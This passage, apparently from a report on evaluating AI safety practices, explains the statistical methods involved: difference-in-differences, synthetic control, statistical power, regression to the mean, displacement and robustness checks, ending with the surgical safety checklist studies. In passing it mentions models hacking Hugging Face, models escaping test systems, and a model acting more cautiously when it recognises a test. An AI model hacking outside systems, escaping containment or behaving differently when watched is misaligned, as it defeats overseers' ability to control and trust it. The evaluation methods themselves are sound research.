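Between quarters 1 and 2, A's incidents fall by 10 and B's don't change, which correctly gives an effect of −10. Between quarters 2 and 3, B's incidents fall by 10, while those of A, already treated, fall by 20. Using A as the comparison group therefore makes B's framework appear to add 10 incidents. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so it estimates an effect of zero, although the frameworks prevented 50 incidents in total. Bonabi and colleagues mention this kind of bias as a reason to study a sudden ban instead of gradual adoption.

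Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method, also from 2021, avoids the bad comparisons. It estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters, *g*, in each period, *t*:

*effect(g, t) = change since the period before g among units that adopted in g − the same change among units that have not adopted by t*

The evaluator then averages these effects, such as over all adopters in their first year. In the example, the method recovers A's effect of −10 in quarter 2. It cannot estimate an effect for quarter 3 because no untreated developer is left by then. The regression appears to provide more, but the data do not support it.

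The same thing happens with the real frameworks. All seven companies had at least a draft by February 2025, so there is no untreated comparison within this group after that date. Anthropic's usable period is therefore at most 17 months. Only about eight of those months are free of anticipation, because the remaining companies were presumably preparing their own frameworks after the Seoul promise in May 2024. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the promise, so it has almost no such period.

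Eight months is too short to detect the effect of a practice that works slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index was growing by about eight points a year before 2024, so a framework that cut one developer's growth by a tenth would have lowered that developer's score by only about half a point over eight months. Some companies also lack a useful earlier record. xAI released its first model in November 2023, after Anthropic's framework appeared, so it has no public capability series from before the framework.

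### Whether rivals can form a donor pool

A short pause or a new filter at one developer leaves more potential donors than a framework that everyone adopted, but still only a few. With five donors, the smallest possible placebo p-value is 1/6, or about 17%, even if the practice halves the company's growth. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 donors.

Adding smaller companies would enlarge the comparison group but weaken the comparison, because their models improve for different reasons. A small developer can catch up by copying published methods, while a leader has to find new ones. Chinese developers are closer in ability, but US export controls on advanced chips affect them differently. The US tightened those controls in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's framework appeared, so comparing Anthropic with a synthetic control built from Chinese companies would partly measure the effect of chip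 policy.

If the outcome is a capability score, the leading developer has no valid synthetic control, because every weighted average of other companies' best scores is below its own. Anthropic was in this position in the summer of 2026, while Claude Fable 5 held the record. Synthetic difference-in-differences allows a constant gap between the leader and the companies it is compared with, but it assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the safety practice. That is doubtful when the other companies are trying to catch up.

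Shared hardware and methods don't necessarily bias a comparison between developers. A chip shortage that slows them all equally, for example, cancels out. But Google designs many of its own chips, so a shortage of Nvidia's would probably slow it less than it would slow its competitors. A generalised synthetic control can in principle allow for such differences, but with only half a dozen companies, each with a few major releases a year, the estimates would be little better than guesses.

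Spillovers are a more serious problem because both difference-in-differences and synthetic control assume that the practice doesn't affect the untreated units. In the next table, a filter prevents 10 incidents a month at the company that adopts it, and a rival responds in one of three ways.

| What happens at the rival | Change at the adopter | Change at the rival | Estimated effect | Change in total incidents |
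|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| It copies part of the filter | −10 | −5 | −5 | −15 |
| Blocked users move to it | −10 | +6 | −16 | −4 |

When comparison companies copy the filter, the estimate is half the filter's true effect, even though its wider benefit is greatest in this case. When misuse moves to those companies instead, the estimate is four times the real reduction in harm. An evaluator who wants to know whether the public is safer should therefore also look at total incidents across the companies that users might move between.

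A pause can also change the capability of the rivals used for comparison. If a pause leaves one developer three points behind where it would otherwise have been, and a rival gains an extra point by hiring its researchers or winning its customers, the estimated effect is four points. If the rival instead reduces its own efforts because the leader has slowed down, the estimate will understate how much capability the leader lost.

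The practices of 2026 offer few clean comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer, so each is a poor donor for the other's synthetic control. But excluding each from the other's donor pool removes one of the few similarly capable companies.

A synthetic control built from frontier developers could still usefully show how one company's path differed from the others', but it could not provide a convincing significance test. Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that perfunctory applications, which ignore the context and the characteristics of the data, can produce misleading estimates. A study with five interdependent donors could easily be such an application.

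### Comparisons inside one company

Comparing parts of one company avoids many of these problems. Its products share models, staff and publicity, so a new model or a scandal is more likely to affect the treated and untreated parts alike. The company also knows which traffic a practice covered, though outsiders would usually need its data.

One option is to compare harm categories. A developer that introduces a malware filter could compare malware incidents with fraud incidents, which the filter doesn't screen. Growth in users should raise both. The comparison fails if a new model is much better at programming but no more persuasive, or if criminals who can no longer get malware turn to fraud instead.

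Regions can also serve as comparison groups when a law or phased launch makes a practice apply in some countries first. For example, X announced a block on Grok's sexualised images in places where they are illegal. The main weakness, as the Italian ban shows, is that users can disguise their location. Suppose two regions have 100 incidents each, and a filter in one of them halves the incidents in the traffic it sees. If users responsible for a fifth of that region's incidents disguise their location, the company's logs will show 40 incidents there and 120 in the other region. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −80, but total incidents fell by only 40. Grouping accounts by their location before the filter began avoids this error, as long as users don't open new accounts.

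When a practice applies only to some access tiers, customers in the other tiers can serve as a comparison group. X's first limit on Grok, for example, exempted paying users, so people who were already paying could show whether the fad was fading anyway. If their daily images fell by 30% over the following week, free users' images would probably have fallen by a similar amount without the limit. The group has to exclude people who subscribed after the limit, because they may have done so to keep making such images. The comparison is still imperfect, because fewer public images from free users could give paying users fewer ideas to copy.

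Consumer and business tiers often follow different trends, for example because students stop using a chatbot in the summer. If a filter covers only malware requests in the consumer tier, a triple difference can allow for these trends by first comparing malware with other harm categories within each tier.

| Change in monthly incidents | Malware | Other harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer tier (malware filter) | −5 | +10 | −15 |
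| Business tier (no filter) | +4 | +6 | −2 |

Even without a filter, malware grew by two fewer incidents than other harms, so the estimated effect is −13 instead of −15. The parallel-trends assumption is now that the difference between malware and other harms would have changed equally in both tiers without the filter. This is often more plausible than assuming that malware itself would have followed the same path in both, but it requires four series with enough incidents in each.

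If the company made only one decision, such as applying a filter in one region and not another, such a comparison is imprecise even with millions of accounts. A local election or news story can affect every account in one region, just as an event in Italy could have affected every Italian programmer. Ten regions that adopt the filter at different times would provide more information than two regions with ten million accounts.

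How the company chooses which groups get the filter first can also bias the estimate. Developers tend to introduce safeguards first where misuse has just surged, and a surge often subsides on its own. The untreated groups had no surge, so subtracting their change would not remove this decline from the estimate. If the company chose the first groups at random, a recent surge would be equally likely in treated and untreated groups.

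## How large an effect must be before the data can show it

Random assignment removes bias, but a study can still miss a real effect if the numbers fluctuate too much. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect when there is a real effect of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. They should calculate power before the practice begins, because a study that is unlikely to detect the expected effect may not be worth doing.

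The smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would fall short by chance. For 80% of estimates to reach significance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

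### Incidents

An illustrative series has 360 incidents in the year before a practice begins and would have another 360 in the year after if the practice had no effect. This yearly count is close to the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. In the series, incidents come in clusters, so the variance is twice what a Poisson model assumes. There is no autocorrelation or seasonal pattern, and reporting stays the same.

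On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the change between the two years is √(2/360 + 2/360), or 0.105. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.295, which corresponds to a fall of about 26%, so the practice would have to prevent 92 incidents a year for the data to show its effect.

That comparison assumes that incidents would otherwise have stayed level. If the evaluator also has to estimate a trend on each side, as in segmented regression, the standard error of the level change doubles. The regression measures the jump at the ends of the two lines, where each line is least certain. The fall then has to be about 45%. (Both figures are somewhat low, because a smaller count after the fall is less precise in percentage terms. Allowing for this gives about 28% and 52%.)

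The average effect over the whole year is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to project the earlier trend up to 12 months ahead. By the simpler formula, incidents would have to fall by about 54% for the data to show it. Two more years of earlier data with the same monthly count would lower this to 31%, but only if incidents followed one trend for all three years and the database counted them the same way throughout.

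Few practices are likely to prevent a quarter of all AI incidents. One that prevents a tenth has only a 17% chance of producing a significant result, even in the simple comparison. An estimated fall must be about 19% or more to be significant, so any study that found a significant fall would report almost twice the true effect or more.

Counting only the incidents a practice could prevent improves power. If a malware filter could affect only 36 of the 360 incidents, and only those 36 are counted, it would have to prevent about 25 of them (roughly 70%) for the data to show an effect. If all 360 are counted, it would have to prevent about 92 (26%).

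### Published power studies

In *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length Relationship*, Linden (2025) generated 10,000 artificial series for each combination of series length, autocorrelation, start date and effect size. Linden then estimated power as the share of series in which segmented regression with Newey-West standard errors found the effect.

The results are easy to misread because Linden reports them as percentages of the baseline. The simulated series start at 10 and have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a 30% increase in level is three standard deviations. In the incident example, the monthly count has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 7.7, so a change of three standard deviations would be about 23 incidents a month.

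The table converts some of Linden's results to standard deviations. They are for 80% power, an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a practice that begins halfway through the series. (The slope figures assume that a 50% increase means 0.5 units per period, as Linden's worked example suggests, because the earlier slope was zero.)

| Periods in total | Smallest detectable level change | Smallest detectable slope change |
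|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.5 per period |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.15 per period |

Extra periods help much more with slope changes, whose effects accumulate. Autocorrelation makes slope changes harder to detect. With 30 periods, the smallest detectable change rises from 0.3 to 0.65 as autocorrelation increases from 0.5 to 0.9. Series of ten periods gave erratic results. Linden advises caution about any study with fewer than 20 periods, because a significant result could easily be a false positive.

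*The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points*, a simulation study prompted by school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, concludes that the design doesn't always need many time points. This is compatible with Linden's results if the effect is large relative to the noise. Average test scores for thousands of pupils can be steady enough for a few observations to suffice, but monthly incident counts are rarely that steady.

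Liu, Ye and colleagues (2019) simulated count data in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*. One set of simulations used Poisson series of independent counts, with a combined change in level and slope of −0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The change was statistically significant in 13% of series with 24 observations, 50% of those with 48 and 90% of those with 64. Each figure comes from only 200 simulated series, so it could be off by several percentage points.

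In Liu and colleagues' simulations, positive dependence between periods increased power. With 48 observations, a dependence of 0.5 raised power from 50% to 91%. Linden found that positive dependence reduced power. The results differ because Linden's model has autocorrelation in the errors, while in Liu and colleagues' model one month's count changes the expected count for the next month, as when misuse inspires imitators. The effect of a practice therefore accumulates over later months in their model.

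In their tables, the power to detect a change of −1 with 24 independent observations is 31% for Poisson counts but 49% for negative binomial counts, although the extra randomness in negative binomial counts should make an effect harder to find. One possible cause is a test that gives too many false alarms. An evaluator should therefore simulate a series like their own instead of copying a figure from a table, and include runs with no effect to check that only about 5% of them come out significant.

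The accuracy of a power calculation also depends on the autocorrelation it assumes. *EQUIP emergency*, a study of efforts to reduce racism, discrimination and stigma in hospital emergency departments, states its assumptions in advance, as an AI evaluator should. Its calculation gives 85% power to detect a moderate effect with 24 observations before the intervention, 12 after it and an autocorrelation of −0.20. If the autocorrelation were +0.20, the standard error would be about 1.5 times as large and the power would fall to roughly 50%.

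### Capability

For capability, suppose the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 15 points a year, and developers release eight record-setting models a year at regular intervals. Their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A safety practice then slows the rise to 12 points a year.

These assumptions are realistic. Epoch AI's September data contain 13 record-setting models in 21 months, or seven or eight a year. Their scores scatter around the fitted line by about 1.2 points. When Epoch launched the index, it said five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the slowdown would mean a doubling every five months instead of every four.

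The standard error of the new slope is:

*1.5 / √Σ(t − t̄)²*

*t* is each model's release date in years, and *t̄* is the average date. Twelve models released over 18 months give a standard error of about 1.0 points a year, so the smallest detectable slowdown is about 2.8 points a year, just below the three-point slowdown in the example. Detecting the slowdown could take more or less time under other assumptions.

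| Assumption | Time after the slowdown begins |
|---|---|
| Earlier trend known exactly, and no jump when the practice begins | About 11 months |
| Earlier trend known exactly, but a jump is possible | About 18 months |
| Earlier trend estimated from an equally long period | About 23 months |
| As in the second row, but neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 | About 2 years |

The errors are probably correlated, because successive records often come from models in the same family, which share strengths on particular benchmarks. The earlier trend is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That margin of about a fifth in each direction is as large as the slowdown in this example.

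A short pause is much harder to detect. If all progress stopped for two weeks and then resumed at the old pace, the series would end up about 0.6 points below its earlier path, far less than the three-point margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score. Even if the evaluator knew the earlier trend exactly, detecting a lasting gap of that size would take about 53 record-setting models, or more than six years of releases. With one year of releases, the shortest detectable halt would be about five weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause stopped only some of its training, so its effect was probably even smaller.

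Epoch published a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model, depending on its release date. A model that barely beat Fable 5's June record would have fallen within that interval if released any time before mid-September. Progress could therefore have nearly stopped for three months without producing a score outside the interval.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related problem, because a model may have an ability that the tests fail to reveal. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this in theory. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is:

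*1 − e^(−rd)*

Here *d* is how far the model has passed the threshold, and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests per unit of danger. With *r* = 1, *d* has to reach 1.6 before the tests have an 80% chance of detecting that the model has passed the threshold. If the tests are sparser at higher levels, measured danger can level off while real capability keeps rising, and an evaluator could mistake that plateau for the effect of a safety practice.

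### Rare, severe events

The most serious incidents are too rare for either calculation. If severe events occur independently at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year without any is *e*⁻³, or 5%, so a year with no events just barely rules out that rate at the 5% level. If the average is one a year, 37% of years will have none.

Clustering makes a year without events even less informative. Under a negative binomial model with a mean of three events a year and an α of 0.5, the chance of such a year is 16%.

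The expected rate is usually uncertain too. If a developer had three severe incidents last year and none this year, the drop is not statistically significant. If the risk were the same in both years, all three incidents would happen in the first year one time in eight. A drop to zero would have to start from at least six incidents to be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary two-sided test.

A short pause provides almost no evidence about rare events such as serious escapes from test systems. If these escapes happen twice a year, a two-week pause has a 93% chance of passing without one even if it has no effect on the risk. Showing that the rate is below one every ten years would take 30 years without an escape.

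### Ways to raise power

Linden suggests collecting data more often when a series is short. Weekly counts give the evaluator more points for estimating noise and can separate events that happened in the same month. But counting by week instead of by month does not add incidents, so the simple comparison still requires a fall of 26%.

Neighbouring weeks also resemble each other more than neighbouring months do. If disturbances fade at a constant rate, a monthly autocorrelation of 0.2 corresponds to a weekly one of about 0.7. An evaluator who used the monthly value for weekly data would greatly overstate the study's power. Weekly data help even less with capability trends, because developers still release only a few record-setting models a year.

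Counting near misses offers a larger gain because they are more common than harm. With ten times as many events, or 3,600 a year, the smallest detectable fall in the simple comparison shrinks to about 9%. This assumes that near misses fall in the same proportion as harm, which isn't true for some practices. If a filter stops 20 of 100 attacks that would have caused harm, and the developer records the blocked attacks as near misses, near misses increase because the filter works. Near misses are therefore most useful when the practice doesn't affect how anyone detects or classifies them.

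Pooling data from several developers that introduced the same practice makes smaller effects detectable. In the simple comparison, a developer with 90 incidents a year would need a fall of about 45% for the data to show it, while four such developers together would need 26%. The developers have to share their data in a common format, and pooling does not average out the effect of a news story that affects all of them. If the correlation between their random errors is 0.3, four developers provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

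The pooled estimate is also an average across developers. If a filter halves incidents at two developers and has no effect at the other two, the pooled effect is a 25% fall, which does not match the effect at any of them. Separate estimates would show the difference, but each would again have low power because its series is small.

### Testing many practices

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy when evaluators test many practices. Suppose they study 100, of which 10 reduce incidents by a tenth and 90 do nothing. With 17% power, they will detect one or two of the effective practices. About two of the other 90 will show a statistically significant reduction by chance, so more than half of the apparent successes will be false. With 80% power, they would detect eight of the effective practices, and only about a fifth of the apparent successes would be false.

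The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 practices, each test would use a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but raises the smallest detectable fall in the simple incident comparison from 26% to 33%. If the evaluator also has to estimate trends, the smallest detectable fall rises from 45% to 56%.

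A less strict method, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The evaluator orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the limits are 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second and 0.75% for the third. The evaluator finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values.

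This method suits a survey that looks for practices worth studying further. Bonferroni is safer if a single false positive would be harmful, for example by leading a government to make an ineffective practice compulsory. Both corrections have to count every test that anyone ran, published or not. If 20 companies each test one filter and only the company with a significant result publishes, readers cannot correct for the other 19 tests.

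### Reporting a null result

A practice may have had an effect even if the result is not statistically significant. The evaluator should report a confidence interval, which is the range of effects that the data do not rule out, and compare it with the effect predicted in advance.

In the incident example, suppose the count falls from 360 to 342, a drop of 5%. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the simple comparison and for one that also estimates trends, assuming both give an estimated drop of 5%.

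| Analysis | Largest fall not ruled out | Largest rise not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 23% | 17% |
| Trends estimated as well | 38% | 44% |

If the developer had predicted that its filter would halve incidents, either analysis would be good evidence against that prediction. If it had predicted a fall of 10%, neither would be much evidence for or against it. A useful report of the second analysis would include the sentence "The data rule out a fall of more than 38% and a rise of more than 44%, but not the predicted fall of 10%."

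Calculating power after the study from the observed 5% effect adds no information, because the calculated power depends only on the p-value. The evaluator should instead report the smallest effect the study was designed to detect.

Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes far more data. Suppose a practice has no effect, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than 10%. With the same clustering, the simple comparison would need about 2,800 incidents a year.

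A capability estimate should also come with a range. If eight record-setting models in the year after a pause show growth of 14 points a year, the 95% interval runs from about 10.4 to 17.6, even if the evaluator already knows how much the scores scatter. The data would rule out a fall from 15 points a year to 10, but not a fall to 12.

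## Ruling out concurrent changes and other explanations

A statistically significant fall in incidents does not show what caused it. If incidents drop by 30% after a developer introduces a filter, the filter could be the cause, but so could a new model, a change in reporting or the end of an unusually bad month. The evaluator has to look for data that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

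### Regression to the mean

AI safety practices often follow incidents, and this timing can make a useless practice look effective. For example, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, and X restricted Grok after a flood of sexualised images.

Suppose incidents average 10 a month and vary only by chance. After a month with 16, a developer introduces a new rule. The expected count for the next month is still 10, so incidents should fall by about 38% even if the rule has no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a less extreme one.

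If the incidents are independent, about one month in 20 will have 16 or more, and there is a 70% chance of at least one such month in two years. The following month will have fewer than 16 incidents 95% of the time, so if a developer introduced a rule after every such month, the rule would almost always appear to work.

How far the count falls depends on the correlation between neighbouring months, ρ:

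*expected next count = average + ρ × (latest count − average)*

If months are independent, ρ is zero and the expected count returns fully to the average. This is the simplest case that *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes. If ρ is 0.5, the expected count is 13 in the next month and 11.5 in the one after. A spike with a lasting cause, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, may not subside at all.

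Fitting a trend can make the bias last longer. If a series has 11 months with 10 incidents each and then one with 16, a straight line fitted to those 12 months slopes upwards and predicts an average of 13.3 incidents a month over the next year. If the count returns to 10, the rule appears to prevent a quarter of incidents. The evaluator should repeat the analysis without the month that prompted the rule, and distrust a result that disappears.

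*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* also recommends looking at periods without an intervention and using a control group. For an incident series, the evaluator can find earlier months with a similar spike but no new rule, and see how far the count fell afterwards. A control group helps only if it had a similar spike.

The same bias affects practices aimed at extreme users. *Implementation Science Workshop* discusses it in a programme for the heaviest users of health care, who would probably have needed less care the next year even without the programme. A developer that sends warnings to the accounts with the most blocked requests should expect those accounts to improve even if nobody reads the warnings.

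### New models and surges in use

When a new model and a filter arrive on the same day, the evaluator can sometimes separate their effects by looking at each model's incident rate. In a hypothetical case, the filter covers both the new model and the old one, and the overall rate falls from 10 incidents per million requests to 6, a drop of 40%. The old model still handles a third of requests, and its rate fell only from 10 to 8, while the new model's rate is 5. The filter's effect is therefore probably closer to 20%, and the rest of the drop comes from users moving to a safer model. This assumes that the people who kept the old model use it as they did before.

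When use surges, incident rates are a better measure than incident counts, but rates have trends too. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an index of AI incidents grew by roughly 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by more than half each year. Almost any practice that began in that period would have been followed by a lower rate, so an evaluator would have to show that the rate fell faster than before, and three yearly values are too few to show that.

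Product changes can also distort a series. OpenAI dropped a ChatGPT feature called discoverable links in 2024, and removing existing links made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. The report excluded these removals because, with them included, the total would have fallen in 2025 even if other actions had increased fivefold. An intervention log should list product changes and model launches as well as safety practices.

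### Several practices at once

Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, restricted work on Astra and expanded its monitoring. Monthly data could at best show the combined effect of these practices.

The effects of practices that start together can be separated if the practices act on different harms. Suppose a developer introduces a malware filter and identity checks on the same day, and malware incidents then fall by 30% and fraud by 10%. The filter does not screen for fraud, so the fall in fraud is attributed to the identity checks. If the checks also cut malware incidents by 10%, the filter must have cut the remaining incidents by about 22% to bring them down to 70% of their original level.

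Even with perfect data, the effect credited to each practice may depend on the order in which the practices were introduced. If either of two practices alone would cut incidents from 100 to 50, and both together would cut them to 25, then the first one introduced prevents 50 incidents and the second prevents 25. A developer deciding whether to drop one of them needs the smaller number, because the other practice would stay in place.

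### Displacement

Displacement means a practice moves harm elsewhere instead of preventing it. Blocked users may switch to a rival's model, as in the earlier spillover example, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

Displacement is hard to detect because the harm that leaves one developer spreads across many others. Suppose one developer accounts for 60 of 360 incidents a year, and a filter moves 30 of those 60 to other developers. With the same clustering as in the earlier power calculations, a simple comparison of two years has about a 76% chance of detecting the developer's fall from 60 to 30, but only about a 13% chance of detecting the rise from 300 to 330 among everyone else. A study would therefore probably detect the fall and miss the displacement, even though total harm had not changed.

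To check whether harm moved to other models, an evaluator can count incidents of the specific harm the filter targets across all models. The count should include incidents where the model was never identified, because open-weight models leave no central usage logs that could link them to an incident. If malware incidents at the developer fall by 20 while those involving open-weight or unidentified models rise 8 above their earlier trend, the best estimate is that 40% of the harm moved. If the filter caused that rise, the rise should begin soon after the filter was introduced and involve models good enough to replace the filtered one.

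### Risk compensation

People may take more risk when they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Insurers face a similar problem, called moral hazard, when customers become less careful because they are insured. The glossary of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes how much people do something from how carefully they do it. Dividing incidents by use therefore adjusts for an increase in activity but not for a decline in care.

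For example, a coding agent might make 100 dangerous mistakes a month. Its users check 80% of its actions, so 20 mistakes get through. A new safeguard halves the mistakes to 50, as designed. But users feel safer and check only 60% of actions, so 20 mistakes still get through and the number of incidents does not change.

To find out whether this happened, the evaluator needs data on users' behaviour, such as the share of actions they review or how long they let an agent run unattended. Timing also helps, because if a developer switches a safeguard on before announcing it, any decline in care should come after the announcement.

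### Adapting to the measure

A metric can improve because people or models learn to satisfy it. If a developer trains its model on a published set of jailbreaks, the model's refusal rate might rise from 60% to 95% on that set but only from 60% to 65% on new jailbreaks. A company under pressure to report fewer incidents might classify more of them as near misses. A model might also behave more cautiously when it recognises a test.

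Evaluators can check for adaptation to the official measure by adding a second one that nobody has trained for or is rewarded for improving. This could be a private set of jailbreaks that outsiders replace after each use, or a regular audit of incidents that the company classified as minor. If the official measure improves much more than the second one, adaptation probably explains the difference.

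### Procedures for testing a result

A placebo-date test applies the analysis to dates on which nothing happened:

1. Keep only the data from before the practice, leaving out any months in which people anticipated it.
2. Pretend that the practice began in each possible month and repeat the whole analysis.
3. Count how many of these false dates produce an effect at least as large as the real one.

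With 36 earlier months and three months on each side of the date, there are 31 placebo dates. If two of them show a fall as large as the real one, chance alone produces such a fall fairly often. Counting the real date as well, the p-value is 3/32, or 9%. This is only a rough estimate because neighbouring dates share most of their data, and the 36 months contain just six separate six-month stretches. If the practice followed a spike, the fairest placebo dates are those just after earlier spikes.

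A test of an unaffected outcome tracks a harm that the safety practice should not change but that other explanations would. For a malware filter, this could be leaks of private data, because press attention and user growth affect both leaks and malware incidents. If malware incidents fall by 30% and leaks by 25%, a shared cause probably explains most of the drop in malware incidents. If leaks stay stable while malware incidents fall, a general decline in reporting is less likely, but a new model that is worse at writing malware could still explain the drop.

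If a practice works, more of it should have more effect, a pattern called dose-response. If a developer extends a filter from 10% to 40% and then to all of its traffic, incidents should fall at each stage. A new model that spreads at the same pace could produce the same pattern, so a decrease in the dose is especially useful evidence. If incidents rise during a week when the filter fails and fall once it works again, few other explanations fit.

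The evaluator should also check for intermediate signs that the mechanism worked. For example, a malware filter must block requests to reduce the usable malware attackers get. If incidents fall by 50 but the filter blocked only 12 requests, it cannot have directly prevented most of the 50. Attackers may have stopped trying, but then the number of attempts should also have fallen.

### How far trends may diverge

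Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth's method measures how far the parallel-trends assumption behind difference-in-differences can be violated before the finding no longer holds. It builds on the intuition that the groups' trends should not diverge much more after the practice is adopted than they did before (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022).

One version uses a multiplier, *M*. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026) applies it to a health programme and explains that *M* = 0 means exactly parallel trends, while *M* = 1 allows a departure from them as large as the largest one before the programme. The next table shows invented rates of harmful answers per million requests in two regions, one of which gets a filter in quarter 5.

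| Quarter | Region with filter | Region without | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | |
| 2 | 53 | 42 | 11 | +1 |
| 3 | 54 | 45 | 9 | −2 |
| 4 | 58 | 48 | 10 | +1 |
| 5 | 54 | 50 | 4 | −6 |

The simple estimate is −6. The largest earlier change in the gap was 2, so each unit of *M* allows the trends to diverge by another 2 in either direction. If each region handles 200 million requests a quarter, random error adds about 2 more.

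| *M* | Possible effect | With random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −8 to −4 |
| 1 | −8 to −4 | −10 to −2 |
| 2 | −10 to −2 | −12 to 0 |
| 3 | −12 to 0 | −14 to +2 |

The finding fails at *M* = 2, where the range first includes zero. The evaluator can therefore report that the filter reduced harmful answers unless the trends diverged at least twice as much as their largest divergence in the previous year. Whether that is plausible is a matter of judgement, because three earlier changes provide little evidence and an election in one region could easily cause a larger divergence.

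Adding the random error this way is a simplification. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the earlier differences, which widens the range. The limit applies to each quarter's change, so *M* = 1 would allow a divergence of 4 by the second quarter of the filter.

A second version of the method suits groups whose gap was already changing. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), *M* = 0 then means the earlier trend continues in a straight line, and larger values allow it to bend. If the gap had gone 13, 12, 11, 10 and then 4, the straight line would predict 9, so the effect would be −5. Allowing the slope to change by up to 1 would give a range from −6 to −4, before accounting for random error.

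Both versions use past trends to judge later ones, which can make a result look more secure than it is. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) warns about cases in which earlier trends are parallel but the comparison group then departs from its own earlier trend. In the example, suppose the final rates were 60 with the filter and 56 without it. The gap is still 4 and the finding still fails at *M* = 2. But the region with the filter has continued its earlier rise, and the whole "effect" comes from a jump in the other region. Anyone using the method should therefore also plot each group separately.

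### The surgical safety checklist

In surgery, a safety practice looked much better in its first study than in a later, larger one. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Staff use the checklist to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the timing of antibiotics. The study compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both decreases were statistically significant.

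*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with about 106,000 afterward. The province was preparing to publish hospitals' compliance at the time. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 for the odds ratio), and complications barely changed.

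The 95% confidence interval for the Ontario result runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Checklists could therefore still have a modest benefit, but not one close to the near-halving in the first study.

In *When checklists work and when they don't*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped to develop the checklist, argues that many Ontario teams were probably not using it. He points out that the province required no team training and relied on hospitals' own reports of compliance. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, but observers found that staff followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Gawande adds that the study was too small to confirm a 9% fall in deaths, and that three months was too soon. His objection about timing is weaker, because Urbach and colleagues found similar results with longer and shorter periods.

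Incomplete use of the checklist is a plausible explanation, but the Ontario data can't be used to test it because reported compliance barely varied, never falling below 98% after June 2010. If supporters can attribute every disappointing result to poor use, no result can count against the checklist. An evaluator needs to measure actual use from the start and decide in advance how much use a fair test requires.

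In the first study, Haynes and colleagues did measure use, by recording how often staff carried out all six safety steps. The share of patients for whom they did so rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, though the results for individual hospitals are less consistent.

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after | Fall in complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
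| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 28% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% | 74% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 4% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% | 41% |

Hospitals that improved most on the six steps did not see the largest falls in complications. But better use of antibiotics is a convincing explanation for the improvement at hospital 5. The share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96% there, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, enough to explain the entire drop in complications. Hospital 1 already carried out nearly all the steps, so its improvement has no similar explanation. Better teamwork may have helped, or staff may have performed better because they knew about the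 study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the results, but staff without an observer still knew about the study.

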